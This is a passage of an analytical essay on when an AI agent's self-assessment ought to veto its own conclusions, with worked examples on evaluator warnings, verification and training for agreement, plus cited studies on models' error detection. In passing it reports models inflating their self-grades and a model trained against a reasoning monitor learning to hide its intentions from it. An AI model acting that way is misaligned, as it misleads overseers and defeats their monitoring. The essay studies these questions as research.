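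A dissociated agent's self-assessment must also lack a record of how often the conclusions the agent kept were sound. With such a record, the fact that the agent had kept a conclusion could count in the self-assessment as evidence for that conclusion. This wouldn't be bootstrapping, because the record would come from comparing the agent's decisions with the facts.

### A thousand warnings

Agolli illustrates the fifth step with 1,000 conclusions, each with a warning. The warnings are right 90% of the time, so 900 of the conclusions are unsound and 100 are sound. An agent gains one point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses one for keeping an unsound conclusion, and scores zero for giving a conclusion up. The signal is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones.

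| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion (deference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Without the signal, the agent should defer, because only 10% of the original thousand conclusions are sound. With the signal, it can keep 140 of them, about 68% of which are sound.

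To see how good the signal has to be, let π be the share of these conclusions that are sound. The signal is present for a fraction *s* of the sound ones and a fraction *u* of the unsound ones. Keeping a sound conclusion gains *v*, and keeping an unsound one loses *w*. Following the signal beats deference if its expected gains exceed its expected losses:

π × *s* × *v* > (1 − π) × *u* × *w*

Rearranging gives

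*s* ÷ *u* > [(1 − π) × *w*] ÷ [π × *v*]

In the example, π is 0.1 and the gain and loss are equal, so the signal must be more than 9 times as likely to appear with a sound conclusion as with an unsound one. It is 19 times as likely, which is enough.

A signal can be more common among sound conclusions and still be too weak to justify overriding the check. If it were present for 80% of the sound conclusions and 20% of the unsound ones, it would be only 4 times as likely for the sound ones. An agent that relied on it would keep 80 sound conclusions and 180 unsound ones and score −100, so it should defer to the check.

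The threshold also depends on the penalty for mistakes. If keeping an unsound conclusion lost three points instead of one, the signal would have to be more than 27 times as likely for sound conclusions as for unsound ones, and relying on even the original signal would score 95 − 135 = −40. A more accurate evaluator also raises the threshold. If the warnings were accurate only 60% of the time and the gain and loss were equal, the threshold would fall to 1.5, and the 80% and 20% signal would be good enough.

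### A reliable check that is wrong when it matters

So far, the self-assessment has only repeated the evaluator's warning. Agolli next gives it some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check of the disputed inference. The process that decides which conclusions to keep uses the signal but not this check. The 1,000 conclusions now divide as follows:

| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound |
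|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Failed | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Passed | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Failed | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is based only on the check's result. It approves all 60 conclusions that pass, because 40 of them are sound, and rejects all 940 that fail, because only 60 of those are sound. It is therefore right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions.

But the veto makes a difference only when the self-assessment rejects a conclusion that the agent would otherwise keep, as with the 101 conclusions in the second row. The veto would remove 57 sound conclusions and 44 unsound ones, lowering the agent's score from 50 to 37.

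The self-assessment does so badly here because it is much more likely to be wrong when the signal and the check disagree. Of its 80 mistakes, 76 are among the 122 conclusions where they disagree and only 4 are among the 878 where they agree. So its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it should overrule the agent.

Being right 920 times out of 1,000 is less impressive than it sounds, since a self-assessment that rejected everything would be right 900 times. But the selection effect doesn't depend on this, and it applies to any checker that can overrule. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) takes a similar approach to methods that override a language model's most common answer. It counts the wrong answers that overrides correct and the right answers they spoil, rather than relying on a method's general accuracy.

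Agolli also gives a general condition: an agent that relies only on its self-assessment's information will never withdraw a conclusion worth keeping, whatever the gains and losses, if and only if the signal would add nothing to that information about which conclusions are sound. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the signal there adds a great deal.

### Why the disputed conclusions still need checking

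The self-assessment's rejections are still informative. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 rejected ones are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 approved ones. The agent can use this difference when deciding what to tell other people.

Suppose that reporting a sound conclusion earns a point and reporting an unsound one loses a point. The agent can also pay 0.2 points to verify a conclusion first, which reveals whether it is sound and prevents the agent from reporting it if it isn't. These are the total scores for reporting the conclusions the agent has kept:

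| Conclusions | Report without verifying | Verify first |
|---|---|---|
| 39 that the self-assessment approves | 37 | 30.2 |
| 101 that it rejects | 13 | 36.8 |

Verifying a conclusion is worthwhile when the chance that it is unsound is greater than 0.2, the number of points deducted for verifying it. The agent should therefore keep all 140 conclusions but verify only the 101 disputed ones. Its reports then earn 73.8 points, compared with 50 if it verifies nothing and 67 if it verifies everything.

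An agent might have good reason to keep using a conclusion in its own investigation, but also to mark it as contested or postpone an action it can't undo. The agent in the library case could keep looking for ways to exploit the function, but ask an engineer to confirm the flaw before filing a report.

The agent doesn't have to be akratic to get these benefits. As Agolli acknowledges, it could approve every conclusion it keeps while recording which ones failed the check, and it would do just as well. The agent benefits from having two sources of information about its reasoning, and it would lose some of that information if a veto, or anything else, forced them to agree.

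### Why rewarding agreement doesn't help

Instead of using a veto, developers could reward an agent during training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. This seems more even-handed because either could change, but the agent could earn the reward by giving up every conclusion its self-assessment rejects, or by learning to approve whatever it concludes. Agolli calls the second an echo.

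Which change would be an improvement depends on the agent. Suppose an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects it, but the agent keeps it anyway. The conflict looks the same as in the library case, but this agent should give up its conclusion, while the library agent needs a better-informed self-assessment.

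Agolli makes the point more precise with two groups of 1,000 conclusions that have received warnings. In each group, 100 conclusions are sound, the agent keeps 140, and its self-assessment rejects all 1,000. The groups differ only in which conclusions the agent keeps:

- In the first group, 95 of the 140 are sound. A veto lowers the agent's score from +50 to 0, while an echo raises the number of correct self-assessments from 900 to 950.
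- In the second group, 45 of the 140 are sound. A veto raises the agent's score from −50 to 0, while an echo lowers the number of correct self-assessments from 900 to 850.

The two groups have the same number of warnings, conflicts and approvals. A rule based only on these counts has to treat both groups alike, although they need opposite repairs. To choose the right repair, somebody has to find out which disputed conclusions are sound.

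Rewarding agreement can also discourage improvement. If the auditing agent had at first missed the problem with the identifiers in its self-assessment and then learned to detect it, its self-assessments would conflict with its conclusions more often until it also learned to give up such conclusions. And a self-assessment that always agrees with the agent's decision can't provide further information about whether the decision was right.

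Nobody seems to have trained a model specifically to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree. But related methods have made both less accurate, since unaided review led models to abandon right answers and self-grading led them to inflate their grades. Agolli also cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning eventually learned to hide its intentions from the monitor.

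### Comparative Authority

Agolli proposes replacing the veto with a principle called Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, it has reason to scrutinise the conclusion, but not automatically to withdraw it. Before letting the self-assessment force a withdrawal, developers need evidence that this would make the agent better at telling sound reasoning from unsound among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The self-assessment should be open to correction by reliable information, but should not simply repeat the agent's conclusions.

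One way to follow the principle is to give the self-assessment access to the signal while preserving its own checks. In the example, the self-assessment would then approve both the 39 conclusions that pass the check and the 101 that fail, since most conclusions in each group are sound. The agent would keep the same 140 conclusions without akrasia, and it could still verify the riskier group. The akrasia in this example therefore results from poor access to information, and developers who could improve that access would have no reason to preserve the akrasia.

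The principle may sound like the familiar advice not to trust a fallible checker blindly. Agolli replies that it is tempting to assume that obeying a self-assessment must be an improvement, because the assessment is the agent's own judgment about its justification. The selection effect also makes the advice more specific, since a developer who has measured a checker's accuracy on a thousand typical cases still doesn't know whether to give it a veto.

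### Are real signals good enough?

The figures in the example are invented, so they show that a veto could harm an agent, not that it would harm any existing one. In particular, it may be hard to find a signal that is 19 times as likely to appear when a conclusion is sound as when it is unsound.

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five language models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with a text meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. In one version, they described the other assistant as a specialist in the subject.

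The models were more likely to abandon their wrong answers than their right ones, but usually not by enough to improve their accuracy. As with unaided review, how much more likely they must be depends on their initial accuracy. A model that starts at 90% must be more than nine times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. After the specialist disagreed, accuracy fell for all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Tang and Lin separately tested four newer models on 250 questions, and only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid a loss.

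These results can be roughly compared with Agolli's threshold. When the specialist disagreed, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its right answers and was at most 2.9 times as likely to abandon a wrong one. It therefore kept 83% of its right answers and at least 51% of its wrong ones, so it was at most about 1.6 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. After Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B to judge objections, it still rejected about 42% of correct challenges in a test that used the untrained model's first answers. Even if it had kept every right answer, it would have been only about 2.4 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one.

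Both ratios are far below the 9 that an agent would need to resist an evaluator who is right 90% of the time. If these models responded the same way to such an evaluator, they would do better to defer. The comparison isn't exact, because Tang and Lin's disagreeing assistant always contradicted the model, so its objections carried no information. A model might be more selective when objections are usually right. Still, the evidence so far suggests that Agolli's argument would apply more easily to agents with mediocre evaluators than to the agent in the library case.

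### Sound reasoning and correct answers

Most experiments on models' knowledge of their own errors concern whether an answer is correct, while Agolli's argument concerns whether the reasoning behind it was sound. A signal that tracked only correctness would lead an agent to keep true conclusions it had reached by bad reasoning. Agolli says no study has yet measured the kind of signal the argument requires.

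Researchers don't always distinguish sound reasoning from correct answers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026), for example, presents a detector to distinguish sound from flawed reasoning, but trains it on correct and incorrect answers. The detector also works on factual questions, and the paper concludes that its signal reflects correctness rather than a kind of reasoning. Even a detector trained to recognise valid arguments could detect plausibility instead. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds that models represent validity and plausibility in very similar ways.

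Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, come closer to measuring soundness. They introduced flaws into the reasoning of solutions to maths problems but kept the original answers. For instance, they shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, or replaced the solution with a circular argument. A model can't detect these flaws by solving the problem and comparing answers.

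Nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems but were much worse at recognising the flawed solutions. GPT-5 recognised only 51.6% of them, while Claude Fable 5 did best with 83.4%. People scored 74.5% on an easier set but were close to chance when the flaw was a missing step.

Sun and colleagues then trained a probe on the activations of GPT-oss-20B, a model whose internals are public, recorded just after the model had read each solution. When the model went on to grade the solutions correctly, the probe distinguished sound from flawed ones with about 89% accuracy. It must have used something other than the answer, since the flawed solutions had valid answers too. But its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model wrongly approved, as it would if the probe simply predicted the model's verdict. Another probe, trained on all the solutions, including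 the wrongly approved ones, was still near chance on that group.

This is discouraging for Agolli's argument, because a useful signal has to be right when the self-assessment is wrong. However, Sun and colleagues studied cases where a model approved bad reasoning, not cases where a veto does harm because the self-assessment rejects good reasoning. The models also graded solutions supplied to them, without any warning from an evaluator. So the experiment shows that researchers can separate soundness from correctness, but it doesn't test whether a dissociated agent is possible.

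The difference between soundness and correctness may matter less in practice. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 cases in which a model's written reasoning contained an error but its final answer was right. In 22 cases, the error didn't undermine the support for the answer, often because the model corrected it or because it concerned a side issue. The other two had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. If right answers rarely come from bad arguments, a signal of correctness might be nearly as useful to an agent as a signal of soundness. Agolli's example assumes that all the sound conclusions are true and all the unsound ones are false.

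### Whether the agent is really akratic

Someone who thinks higher-order evidence defeats beliefs could accept the example and deny that it is a problem for their view. They could say that the signal is also evidence about the agent's reasoning, so the agent's total evidence includes both the warning and the signal, and might support keeping the conclusion. The self-assessment would then be mistaken because it left out the signal.

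Agolli agrees that this is possible and points out that such a philosopher could still reject the veto. There is some reason to count the signal as the agent's evidence if the agent has learned to check particular steps of an inference and the signal represents whether those steps succeeded. Agolli adds that the reliability of this check must not depend on the disputed conclusion, and that the warning must not undermine the check. *Dispossessing Defeat* argues that self-doubt can take away a person's access to a reason, and a warning might likewise take away the agent's access to the signal.

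If the signal counts as evidence and is strong enough, the example no longer shows that an agent can rationally believe something its total evidence doesn't support. It shows only that one part of the agent can misjudge what the evidence supports. That is enough for the argument against the veto, but it makes the example less useful to level-splitters.

Another objection is that the agent may not have two conflicting beliefs. Given one prompt, a language model might output that a function is vulnerable, and given another, that its analysis doesn't justify this conclusion. According to Agolli, an agent is really akratic only if it uses the conclusion as a premise in its further reasoning and actions, while its negative judgment affects how it reports the conclusion and whether it asks for verification.

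The case against the veto applies even if the conclusion and the self-assessment are just the outputs of two components. Developers still have to decide whether one should be able to overrule the other, and the selection effect is the same.

### How to test the argument

Agolli proposes four tests. In the first, researchers would measure how much more often a signal accompanies sound reasoning than unsound reasoning among conclusions that received a warning *and* the self-assessment rejects. In the example, the self-assessment rejects 60 sound conclusions and 880 unsound ones, so the signal must be more than 880 ÷ 60, or about 14.7, times as likely for the sound ones. It passes because it is still 19 times as likely.

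The researchers should look at the rejected conclusions in particular, because a signal can be strong enough for the original thousand but too weak for this group. Suppose a weaker signal were present for 60% of sound conclusions and 5% of unsound ones, whether or not they passed the check. It would be 12 times as likely for sound conclusions, above the threshold of 9 for the original thousand. But among the rejected conclusions, the agent would keep 36 sound ones and 44 unsound ones. With this weaker signal, a veto would raise the agent's score from 15 to 23.

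The first test would also need true conclusions reached by bad reasoning and false conclusions reached by good reasoning from misleading information. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a signal tracks sound reasoning or correct conclusions. They would have to vary a warning's accuracy, its source's track record and its assertiveness independently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points to PRM800K, a large collection of maths solutions with each step labelled for correctness, which could supply some of the cases. Since true conclusions with bad supporting arguments may be rare, researchers might have to construct many of them, as Sun and colleagues did.

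In the second test, researchers would change the signal inside an agent while keeping the warning the same. If the agent is dissociated, this should affect which conclusions it keeps but not its self-assessment. Researchers would then keep the signal the same and change the evaluator's record. This should change the self-assessment, but the agent should still keep the conclusions for which the signal is strong. Researchers have already intervened on activations to make Gemma decline more or fewer questions.

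The third test would compare a veto, a reward for agreement, and a self-assessment that can use the signal but keeps its own checks. Each would have a matched control, and the researchers would use a fixed set of sound and unsound investigations that the agent hadn't seen in training. Agolli predicts that the veto will make agents keep fewer of their sound conclusions after misleading warnings. That wouldn't be strong evidence against the veto, because a veto can only remove conclusions and will usually remove some sound ones even when it is worthwhile. The researchers would also need to count the unsound conclusions it removes after accurate warnings. Agolli's more informative prediction is that the self-assessment should reduce conflicts without making the agent less accurate about which conclusions to keep.

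The fourth test checks whether training has changed an agent's judgment or only what it reports. An agent could learn to report that it approves of a conclusion and still be able to locate the error when asked in a different way. Researchers would therefore question it in several ways after training.
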